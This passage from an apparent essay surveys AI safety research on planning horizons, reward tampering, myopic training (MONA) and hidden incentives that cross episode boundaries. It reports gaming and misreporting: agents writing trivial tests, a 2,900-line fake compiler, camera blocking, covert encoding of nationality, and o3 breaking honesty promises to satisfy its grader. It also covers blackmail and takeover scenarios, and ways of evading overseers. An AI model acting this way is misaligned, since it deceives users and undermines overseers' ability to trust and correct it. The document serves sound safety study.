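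Operators also leave the room eventually. Dai worries that one might leave with a harmful but extremely persuasive idea and spread it, and *How BoMAI Might fail* gives the example of an argument that people should do whatever AIs want. BoMAI would have no incentive to spread the idea. Its spread would be a side effect of getting high rewards, much as the damage to Alice's car was a side effect of Bob's insurance fraud. Cohen considers such a catastrophe unlikely, because nothing selects the idea for its effects outside, but accepts that nobody can rule it out. Removing the possibility of such effects would make the system pointless, since its useful answers affect the world in the same way.

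Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously than wrong answers. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gave it high rewards, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that threatening a global catastrophe is probably not BoMAI's most credible option. They also argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This defence works best if the operator knows which actions to avoid. Otherwise, the safe response is to ignore everything BoMAI said in that episode, including any useful answer.

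### Before the limit

The theorem concerns what happens eventually, so it allows harmful behaviour in any finite number of episodes. *How BoMAI Might fail* illustrates this with an angel who stops BoMAI's plans to take over the world as soon as each episode ends. After enough failures the agent would learn that such plans earn no extra reward, and the angel could stop intervening, but without an angel the first plan might succeed.

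Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used a similar point to question whether the special prior was needed. He was commenting on an early draft with a different prior, but the argument applies to both. Whenever a faulty model leads the agent to tamper, the model's predictions differ from those of the correct model, and the faulty model loses probability if its predictions prove wrong. This can happen only finitely many times, so trial and error would eventually eliminate such models even without a special prior. Cohen replied that he wanted a result that didn't rely on dangerous trials. The memory penalty is meant to provide one, since it can lower the probability of a model that has never been tested. But the theorem doesn't rule out such trials.

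Cohen and colleagues give an informal reason for optimism about the early episodes. They argue that a mentor can easily teach BoMAI that it gets no more reward once the door opens. They expect BoMAI to learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. Their argument is plausible for plans that require an early exit, but it doesn't directly address the stored-reward model, in which the operator leaves at the normal time and the stored rewards change later.

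Dai and Christiano also worried about models that simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. A short program might be enough to do this, and the beings might predict the operator accurately for a long time and then mislead the agent on purpose. Cohen put the chance that such models would dominate under the draft's prior at about one in five, and conceded that this was very high. The published prior is quite different, but it penalises memory only during episodes, so a model that simulates such beings between episodes might avoid most of the penalty.

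BoMAI would take too much computation to run. It has to simulate the entire world, along with many alternatives, so that its hypotheses include the true one, and the number of plans it compares grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Cohen and colleagues hope it will guide practical designs, much as the minimax rule for two-player games preceded AlphaZero. A practical version would need a new analysis, because the proof relies on exact Bayesian updating and assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

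### Ordinary training has no sealed room

Most reinforcement learning also divides experience into episodes, but this alone doesn't support the four-step argument. BoMAI satisfies step 1 because its planner adds up only the current episode's predicted rewards, whereas a trained network doesn't necessarily plan this way.

Step 2 usually fails for agents with access to a computer or the internet. The agents that replaced timing functions in Nvidia's kernel tests did so before the evaluation ended, so the change could still affect their scores. An episode boundary would not have prevented this, because it only excludes consequences that come after the episode ends.

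Step 3 fails when the score arrives late. Suppose an assistant gives financial advice on Monday and the customer rates it on Friday. The assistant says nothing more after Monday, but its advice has four days to affect the customer's finances, mood and friends. Designers can prevent these effects from influencing the rating by asking for it before the customer acts on the advice, but then the customer can only rate how good the advice sounds, not how well it worked. BoMAI's operator faces the same limitation.

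The gap between the true diagram and the learned model can arise in any system that learns what its reward depends on, even if its designers have closed every outside route. Ordinary neural network training has no explicit counterpart to BoMAI's memory penalty. Such a penalty would also handicap agents in many jobs. An agent that books flights, for example, has to model airlines that change their prices while it works.

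## How shorter planning horizons change the pressure

Without a sealed room like BoMAI's, an agent that values only reward from the current episode may still have time to gain an advantage outside the task and use it before the episode ends, especially if the episode lasts all day. Designers can shorten the horizon further, so that the agent chooses each action based only on reward over the next hundred steps, or ten, or one. How much this helps depends on how soon an outside advantage makes up for the reward the agent gave up to gain it.

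### When a detour pays

Suppose a system earns r per step by working steadily. It could instead spend k steps on a detour, earning nothing, and then earn r + d per step. Over a horizon of H steps, steady work earns Hr and the detour earns (H − k)(r + d). The detour therefore pays when

d(H − k) > kr,

which means that the extra reward afterwards exceeds the reward given up at the start. Solving for H gives H > k(1 + r/d). If r = 1, d = 0.5 and k = 10, the horizon has to be longer than 30 steps.

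| Horizon in steps | Steady work | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 135 |

The same formula applies to the program that could spend an hour taking over another department's computers and then work twice as fast. If it has enough conjectures to work on, the takeover lets it get through more of them whenever more than two hours remain. Cutting the program's horizon from ten hours to five would not remove the incentive, but cutting it below two hours would.

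Some systems have no fixed horizon but discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the future is endless, the detour yields more than steady work when γᵏ(r + d) > r. In the example, γ must exceed (2/3)^(1/10), about 0.96. At 0.99 the detour is worth 36% more than steady work, and at 0.95 it is worth 10% less. A fixed horizon of ten steps rules out a ten-step detour however large the gain, but discounting never does, because a large enough gain can make up for the delay. Even at γ = 0.5, a ten-step detour would be worth more than steady work if it multiplied the reward per step by more than 1,024.

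The formula is the same whether the reward comes from proofs, chess games or the temperature of a room. It also applies equally to seizing computers and to studying a better method of proof, so a horizon short enough to discourage one also discourages the other.

A system with a short horizon may still finish a detour that it would never have chosen to start. With a horizon of 20 steps, the ten-step detour isn't worthwhile. But if the system completes the first four steps for some other reason, only six remain, and a six-step detour is worthwhile over any horizon longer than 18.

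### Gains that arrive in the same step

If a shortcut takes no time, k is zero and the condition becomes dH > 0, which is true for every horizon. A short planning horizon would therefore not stop a controller from cooling its own sensor, a forecaster from causing a bank run, or a kernel from postponing its work until the timer has stopped.

Some exploits take slightly longer. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of small grid puzzles, including a boat race that rewards the player for entering tiles marked with arrows. The designers want the boat to complete laps, but OpenAI's GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back off. A horizon of two steps is long enough to make this loop worthwhile.

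Short-sightedness might even have encouraged the loop. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps and collected an average recorded reward of 24.07, compared with 9.43 for GPT-5-mini. Neither model had been told the goal or the reward, so their behaviour may partly reflect different guesses about the task. But when Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the recorded reward in several puzzles, that reward rose while a hidden measure of the intended behaviour failed to improve and sometimes fell. Crediting individual steps more precisely did not solve the problem.

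### Replacing foresight with approval

A system that counts only its next reward would never study a better method or do anything else that brings rewards only later. Sebastian Farquhar and other researchers at Google DeepMind propose a solution in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). An overseer judges how useful each action is likely to be for the rest of the task, and the system receives this judgement as an immediate reward.

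In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action a that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of later steps. MONA favours the action that maximises

r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where A is the overseer's approval. In practice, the researchers cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and train on the pieces separately. A reward at step 20 then does nothing to reinforce an action at step 3.

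Suppose steady work earns a reward of 1 now and no extra approval. Studying a faster method earns nothing now, but the overseer understands its purpose and gives it 2 in approval. Breaking into another department's computers also earns nothing now, and the overseer gives it 0 because they don't see how it would help. The three actions score 1, 2 and 0, so the agent studies. The break-in scores 0 even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as theft, or even as harmful.

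The theorem in *MONA* applies the path criterion for instrumental control incentives to one action at a time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, paths lead from an action through each later state to the later rewards, so the agent can have an incentive to control all of those states and rewards. In MONA, only the current reward and approval count as utility, so the agent can have an incentive to control these and the state its action immediately produces, but not any later state or reward.

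This result holds only if later states don't affect the overseer's approval. If the overseer waits to see what happens and then approves of whatever worked, later states affect the agent's utility again. The theorem also covers only the incentives this training creates, so a model could still carry out a long exploit because of something it learned earlier.

### Easy tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

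The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards in each. In one, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. First it wrote ten tests, which another model rated for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. Then it wrote a program, which earned points for passing those tests and lost a few for length. The researchers instructed Gemini to be a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

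Ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the test-writing step with the program's later score, so writing easy tests increased the agent's reward. After about 500 training steps, an agent trained this way was given the task of sorting a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary reinforcement learning achieved the higher recorded score, while MONA did better on separate tests of whether the programs worked.

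It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote good tests. If the rating depended only on correctness, easy tests would score as well as thorough ones, so myopia would remove the agent's reason to prefer easy tests without giving it a reason to write thorough ones. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of the researchers, said he thought that the agent had little tendency to write trivial tests at first, and that the rating model probably gave thorough tests higher ratings even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The researchers had not tried rewarding correctness alone, so the rating model may be partly responsible for the good tests.

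In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application, then used only the summary to decide whether to accept it. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the right answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while income and expenses predicted the right answer only 70% of the time. The agent scored 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so if it ignored nationality it could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

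MONA roughly reached this limit and ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it, although neither agent's summaries triggered the monitor. The ordinary agent had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a teacher with $355 left each year after expenses, it reported a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the teacher was Welsh and "very little disposable income" when the teacher was English. Changing only the nationality on the applications greatly reduced the ordinary agent's score but had little effect on MONA's.

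The monitor apparently didn't cause this concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally made it reward references to nationality instead of penalizing them, and the ordinary agent still conveyed nationality indirectly. They suggest that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in, so the designers expect the agent to push in only one. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The reward for the second box equals the penalty for 100 steps, and episodes last at most 50, so the exploit always earns more if the agent looks far enough ahead to count the second box.

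With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent pushed in one box. With longer horizons, it increasingly blocked the camera. When the researchers changed the grid so that blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent began to cheat only at longer horizons, consistent with the break-even formula. They also started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera, and it unlearned the habit. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, rather than just keeping the agent from discovering the exploit.

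A fourth setting, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried to coordinate, but they always returned to competitive bidding. So even when a long horizon makes an exploit profitable, agents may not reliably learn it.

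In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the released results for neural networks trained on the camera grid, then replaced the ideal approval with learned approval. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of cheating. The approval was the difference between these estimates.

| Training on the camera grid | Blocked the camera and cheated | Did the task as intended |
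|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the others. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and mostly ran each version once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that rarely manages to push a box into the hole has little chance to cheat. The first two rows come from the original researchers' data, so they are not an independent replication of the training.

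The 99.9% also depends on an unusually good overseer. The researchers calculated the ideal approval from an agent that already did the task perfectly and never cheated. This took little computation in the grid, but designers who could do the same for a hard task would have little need to train another agent.

### When approval lets the future back in

Approval from a person is world-directed because it depends on what that person believes. MONA therefore makes an agent safer in one respect by giving it a world-directed objective. The number of tests passed is a closed score that encouraged the ordinary agent to write useless tests. A person's opinion of the tests could discourage this, but it would also give the agent a reason to make its tests look better than they are. MONA does not prevent such persuasion within a single step.

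A subtler problem arises if the overseer predicts results too well. In the earlier example, the agent could take a ten-step detour with 100 steps remaining. If the overseer bases its approval on an accurate forecast of the recorded reward that will follow each choice, the first step of the detour gets an approval of 135. A step of steady work gets an immediate reward of 1 and an approval of 99. The agent takes the detour, as it would under ordinary reinforcement learning, because the approval it receives now already includes all the future rewards.

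The loan experiment produced a similar failure. In one version, the researchers based each summary's approval on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The agent being trained was still myopic, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the other model to the profitable decision, and nationality again influenced the loans.

Filan raised an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who imagines an AI writing a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book and approves because it will sell well, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Filan observed that the danger arises when the overseer can tell that a plan will succeed but not how, since an overseer who foresees nothing will not reward the plan and one who foresees everything will reject it.

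Lindner agreed that prediction markets could put an overseer in this position, but thought it would otherwise be rare. Filan replied that an AI might set up a company or another program to pursue some goal. The overseer could correctly expect the goal to be met but have no idea what the company would do to meet it. This seems a serious difficulty for agents that delegate work, since people delegate to avoid thinking through every step.

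*MONA* recommends that overseers judge an action by whether they can see why it would help, without observing what follows. It ranks this approach as safer than relying on forecasters or simulations. It also ranks it as less restrictive than approving only steps in plans the overseers could complete themselves, which would limit what the agent can achieve.

### What a short horizon costs

An overseer who can't see why an unusual action is good will not approve of it. The standard example is Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts at first took for a mistake. *MONA* concludes that its method would have had difficulty producing such a move. In Go, this would be purely a drawback, because the score rewards exactly what the designers want. When the score is faulty, the same restriction also removes strategies that only appear brilliant.

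Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was the best example. Commentators found the move strange but began to see its purpose once it was on the board. Some openings discovered by Go programs are harder to appreciate, because a player may need to look ten moves ahead to see why they work. Filan suggested training a Go program on approval based on a strong amateur's judgement of positions, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. This would measure how much myopia weakens play in a game with an undisputed score.

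Lindner expected such systems to become much better than their overseers, because people can often recognise a good research proposal that they couldn't have written. *MONA* gives some mathematical support for this. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn from the resulting position. The paper proves that an agent that maximises the immediate reward plus this approval does at least as well as the expert.

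But this guarantee is hard to combine with safety. The obvious way to measure the approval is to let the expert take over and observe the result, as the researchers essentially did with the unchanging model in the loan experiment. The agent can then gain by steering the expert into completing an exploit. To avoid this, the overseer has to predict the expert's success without observing it, and the guarantee weakens as the predictions get worse.

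Designers could choose an intermediate horizon, counting the rewards of the next M steps and relying on approval for the rest. This often helps, but increasing M doesn't always improve performance. *MONA* gives a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best route and earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a route that looks better but earns −91.

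### Whether short-horizon systems can compete

Developers would lose little by avoiding long planning horizons if these barely improved performance. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that the advantage of superior intelligence shrinks as plans extend further into the future. For example, a sophisticated model predicts tomorrow's weather far better than a simple rule does, but neither is much use far enough ahead. So a company with a human chief executive and short-horizon AI engineers might compete well with one run entirely by an AI that makes long-term plans.

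They also cite Swedish army test scores, in which the heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.2 for doctors. These scores are weak evidence because they show who gets these jobs, not how much a far more capable mind could achieve in them. The weather argument is better, at least for strategies that take years.

But many detours pay off long before the future becomes unpredictable. The program that takes over another department's computers needs to foresee only the next few hours. Barak and Edelman also count winning a chess game, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification as short-term goals. An agent might take thousands of steps to write a large program, so a "short-term" system in their sense could have a horizon far beyond the 30 steps in the example.

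One of their own examples shows how much depends on the training. They consider whether an AI programmer that writes the tests for its future work would write a faulty test now to make later tasks easier. They argue that it would not, because training rewards each task separately. The Python experiment supports this reasoning, since the MONA agent didn't learn to write easy tests. The ordinary agent, whose training linked just two steps, did learn to write them, which is almost exactly the behaviour they had dismissed.

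Barak and Edelman's argument about training has held up less well. If every step has some chance of reaching a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk per step, an agent gets through 10 steps about 60% of the time and 100 steps about 0.6% of the time. They therefore expected powerful systems to learn mainly from short-term objectives, and wrote that the success of reinforcement learning had been very limited outside games and other simple settings. Reinforcement learning has since become a standard way to train models that reason and write code.

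The difficulty they identified is real, but developers have found ways to reduce it. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), a small language model trained only on final outcomes succeeded on 76.7% of simulated household tasks needing at most four steps, but on only 53.5% of those needing more than seven. Rewarding intermediate milestones helped more as tasks grew longer, with relative improvements ranging from 26.2% to 73.6%. Developers are also training agents on much larger projects. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues built a set of tasks in which agents reproduce whole scientific papers and earn rewards based on automatically generated marking criteria.

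Rewarding milestones doesn't necessarily make an agent myopic. Lindner pointed out that developers who reward individual steps usually still train the agent to maximise the sum of those rewards, so an early step can be reinforced because it makes a later milestone easier to fake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the opposite risk, in which an agent rewarded only for its final result takes whatever shortcut produces it, such as calling a search tool and then guessing the answer.

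Long tasks also make such shortcuts harder to notice. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests. The gap between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests was at most 21 percentage points for projects under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points for some projects over 25,000 lines. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only stored the answers to the visible tests.

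Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which seems too broad. Weaker models had larger gaps, and a program can fail when its features are combined because its author made mistakes. Project size also explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. Still, a developer who saw only the visible tests could not have distinguished the stored answers from a working compiler.

Developers can train agents for long projects without using a long training horizon. Lindner suggests they could stop an agent after an hour and judge whether its approach is sensible, instead of letting it work for a day and rewarding the result. The interval should be as long as possible without giving the agent time to do irreversible harm. But the break-even formula measures the horizon in steps rather than hours. If next year's agent works ten times as fast, it will take 200 steps in an hour instead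 of 20, and a ten-step detour that used to reduce its total reward will increase it.

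## How training can restore incentives that cross episode boundaries

A developer can cut an agent's horizon to a single step and still get one that gives up reward now to get more later. The break-even formula describes an objective, but training produces the agent's behaviour and may respond to results over a longer period than the objective covers. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), David Krueger, Jan Leike and their colleagues expected myopic agents to have no incentive to carry out long-term plans. But in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed that a myopic objective doesn't guarantee a myopic learner.

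*Auto-induced distributional shift* occurs when a learning system's outputs change the data it receives. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by getting better at prediction, or by driving away readers who are hard to predict, which changes the audience without improving the program.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish three things that people often conflate when they say a system "has an incentive". An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* if the learner would learn the behaviour, more often than by chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. The incentive to drive readers away may be present but hidden from a recommender whose training never connects today's articles with tomorrow's audience. Whether the incentive is hidden depends on the learning algorithm, so a causal influence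 diagram of the recommender and its readers would look the same either way.

### A game against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues built a version of the prisoner's dilemma to find out which algorithms keep such incentives hidden. The agent plays against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on that move and the one before.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
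|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the agent's current reward by 1/2, whatever it did last, and lowers its next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. But the researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the objective includes only the current reward and the agent should defect. Cooperation here represents any sacrifice that changes the environment for later benefit, such as giving up clicks today to make readers more predictable.

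The agent can't see its last move, and its policy is one number, the probability of defecting. When Krueger and colleagues trained it with an ordinary policy gradient, it learned to defect, as intended. On average, each update moves the policy in proportion to how much more defecting earns now than cooperating, which is 1/2 in both rows of the table. Having cooperated last time adds 1 to the reward for either move, so it doesn't affect the difference.

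### Copying the best performers

The researchers then added an outer loop called *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the game. After a set number of steps, it overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, and the outer loop ranked learners only by their reward at the last step of the interval. With large populations, training often produced agents that cooperated with their future selves.

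Suppose one learner has cooperated throughout an interval and another has defected throughout. At the last step the cooperator earns 0 and the defector −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. The outer loop thus selects learners based on the results of earlier moves, even though the learners' own updates don't depend on those results. Those updates keep pushing towards defection, so cooperation spreads only if the copying outpaces them. This fits the findings that cooperation was more common when the intervals were shorter, which gave the outer loop more chances to act, and when the population was larger, which made unusually cooperative learners more likely.

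As a check, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a different outer loop, which used a policy gradient to maximise total reward over the interval. This also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step. This is good evidence that selection over a longer period is enough by itself to restore the incentive.

It can't be the whole explanation, because population-based training produced some cooperation even with intervals of one step. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five cooperating learners, each earning 0. If one switches to defection, it earns 1/2 and the outer loop copies it over another learner. At the next step the original defector earns −1/2, because it follows its own defection, while its copy earns 1/2, so the outer loop overwrites one defector with the other. A step later both earn −1/2, less than the three cooperators, and selection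 starts to remove them. Cooperators do well because a learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated before.

### Mistaking a good situation for a good move

Q-learning can make a similar mistake without any outer loop. With a discount factor of zero, it keeps an average of the immediate rewards that have followed each move and picks the move with the higher average, except that in this experiment it moved at random 10% of the time. If each move were equally likely to follow cooperation or defection, defection would average 0 and cooperation −1/2, and the agent would defect. But the agent usually repeats its previous move, so its average for cooperation gives more weight to the table's reward of 0 for cooperating twice in a row, and its average for defection gives more weight to the −1/2 for defecting twice in a row.

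During a long run of cooperation, the agent's occasional random defections usually earn 1/2, so its average for defection slowly rises. Once that average exceeds its average for cooperation, the agent starts to defect deliberately. The first deliberate defection usually earns 1/2, but most of the following ones earn −1/2, so the average falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. If we ignore the moments of switching, the two averages are equal when the agent cooperates about 89% of the time. In three of five runs, cooperation stayed at around 80–90%.

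In a larger set of 30 runs that included these five, 10 agents mostly cooperated. Cooperation showed no sign of disappearing in longer runs of 50,000 steps. But the researchers had to give each agent a false memory of a defection that earned −1/2 and start it as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, Q-learning always learned to defect. The result shows that a formally myopic algorithm can settle into far-sighted behaviour, but not that this is likely.

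### A prediction that makes the next one easier

The other test used supervised learning, in which a program learns to match its outputs to given answers. At each step the program predicts two random numbers and loses points equal to its squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so its best prediction for each is zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step.

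Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected error now but removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. If that variance is 1, a program that always predicts zero for both numbers has an expected error of 2 per step. A program that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an expected error of about 1.25. The program that caused a bank run benefited from its influence within a single score, so a myopic objective rewarded it. A myopic objective doesn't count the benefit here because it arrives one score later.

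Ordinary training again passed the test. The gradient comes only from the present error, so it pulls the second prediction back towards zero. With population-based training and a large population, the program often learned to make the distorted prediction, even though the definition of the error was the same.

### News readers who become easier to predict

Krueger and colleagues also built a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the reader clicks on an article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click. Seeing a topic at the top always increases that type of reader's interest in it. Readers also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.

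In 20 trials of 20 learners each, the researchers compared ordinary training with population-based training from the same random starting points. In population-based training, an outer loop copied the most accurate learners every ten steps. This improved accuracy faster than ordinary training did, but the mix of readers also changed faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further.

Some of that speed could come from learning sooner, since a recommender that predicts clicks well shows people more of what they already like. Comparing learners at equal accuracy helps separate the two effects. Population-based training caused less drift than ordinary training below about 60% accuracy, and more above it. So only fairly good predictors seem able to exploit the incentive, and a test on weak ones could have missed it. The simulation can't show how large the effect would be on a real service,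 because the researchers wrote the rules for how readers change.

### Moving learners between environments

The proposed remedy is *context swapping*, which rotates the learners through different copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates in copy A gives up 1/2 and moves to copy B. The next learner to enter copy A gets the extra point, so the cooperator falls behind a rival. If there are more learners than steps between rounds of copying, the outer loop compares the learners' scores before any of them returns to an environment it has improved.

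This reduced the unwanted behaviour in the game and the prediction test to nearly the level of ordinary training. It also made Q-learning defect in every run. The one exception was the setup with ten learners and copying at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news service, context swapping had no significant effect on drift under population-based training, and it mainly hampered learning under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this case because the copies diverge. After a few hundred steps, one copy may have mostly sports fans and another mostly readers of political news, so a recommender that moves between them can't predict its audience. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence each other. A company could rotate recommenders among groups of real users, but people in different groups talk to one another.

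### Later systems with openly longer horizons

Later work on recommenders has mostly concerned systems deliberately designed to look ahead. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. The users were also simulated, and they changed their preferences partly to suit what they expected to see. Users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage.

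Both recommenders moved users towards these preferences, but the long-horizon one did so much more strongly. The table shows the total engagement from what users chose, judged by their preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had with random recommendations.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
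|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender scores best in the first column because its users had come to like what it showed them. Judged by their initial preferences, its choices had slightly negative value. The myopic recommender did less damage, but its users' preferences still drifted as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence real recommenders have. YouTube and Meta were already among the companies leading work on reinforcement learning for recommendation, so some real systems may acquire a longer horizon without a hidden outer loop.

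Researchers have also trained language models across episodes on purpose. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, gave an agent up to three attempts at tasks such as Minesweeper and online shopping. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong, and both the reflection and a record of the attempt go into its input for the next one. An action in the first attempt receives credit for

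G = g₁ + 0.6g₂ + 0.36g₃,

where g₁ is the reward that follows it in the first attempt, and g₂ and g₃ are the total rewards of the next two. Giving up one point in the first attempt is therefore worthwhile if it adds more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67 points, to the second.

This raised success rates by 11 percentage points on a box-pushing puzzle, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on shopping, compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes extending this training to a varied set of tasks, with the aim of producing agents that adapt to entirely new ones. The training is designed to produce the behaviour that Krueger and colleagues wanted to keep hidden. That behaviour is fairly harmless in these experiments because each attempt restarts from the same position and only the agent's memory carries over. An agent that worked on a real company's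 files would also find the changes it had made to them earlier.

### What counts as an episode

Jiang and colleagues call each attempt an episode, but their agent learns to sacrifice reward in one episode for reward in another. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, avoids this confusion by distinguishing two meanings of "episode". The *incentivized episode* is the period after an action in which its consequences can directly affect the training gradients, and which training therefore pushes the model to care about. The *intuitive episode* is the natural unit that the designers call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. All three attempts at Minesweeper belong to one incentivized episode.

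If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens after July can affect a gradient. It can be much shorter. Carlsmith's example is an agent that can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If its training leads it to take the point, the incentivized episode is one day. He was unsure whether policy gradients might also strengthen the habits that led to an unexpectedly good day. That effect cancels out in the game test, and it should cancel here too if each update uses only the current policy's actions.

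Designers can easily misjudge how long an episode is. Training rewards a language model for computing things early in a text that help it predict later words, so an episode is longer than a single predicted word, even though it would be natural to treat each word as one. Population-based training also lengthens the episode. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play the strategy game StarCraft 100 times, after which the developers keep the one that does best in the last game. An agent that sacrificed earlier games to do well in the last would have an advantage, even if its own updates treated every game separately.

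The same could happen to a system trained with MONA, which cuts episodes into single steps. If developers trained many such agents and kept the one with the highest recorded score, they would again be selecting on the results of whole episodes. Carlsmith notes that, depending on the details, this kind of selection may be much weaker than gradient descent.

One reader objects that Carlsmith's definition of an episode claims too much, because a definition can settle which events affect the gradients but not what a model will learn to care about from them. Suppose designers could read a network's goals from its internal activity and immediately rewarded it for signs that it cared about next year. The gradients would depend only on the present, yet training would push directly towards a long-term goal. Carlsmith discusses a milder case, in which people reward actions that seem likely to increase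 a company's long-term profit, and still counts the resulting goal as going beyond the episode. The reader seems right that the boundary identifies where the training signal comes from but doesn't limit what a system can learn from it.

Another reader, replying to Carlsmith, suggests defining an episode as roughly everything on a causal path from an action to its reward. This definition is close to the path criterion and covers space as well as time. The chess robot's episode would include the opponent's coffee cup but not a cup in the next room.

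### Whether trained systems come to want reward

Episode length matters most for a system that has learned to pursue reward itself. *Reward is not the optimization target* points out that the policy-gradient formula does not require a network to represent its reward. But there is now evidence that some language models learn to do what they predict will be rewarded.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on fake documents that made opposite claims about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leaders preferred completed tasks, and the other's implied the reverse. The researchers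 put these claims in documents instead of the model's instructions because a capable model might recognise such instructions as a test.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader against users or developers also rose during training, though more clearly in some than in others.

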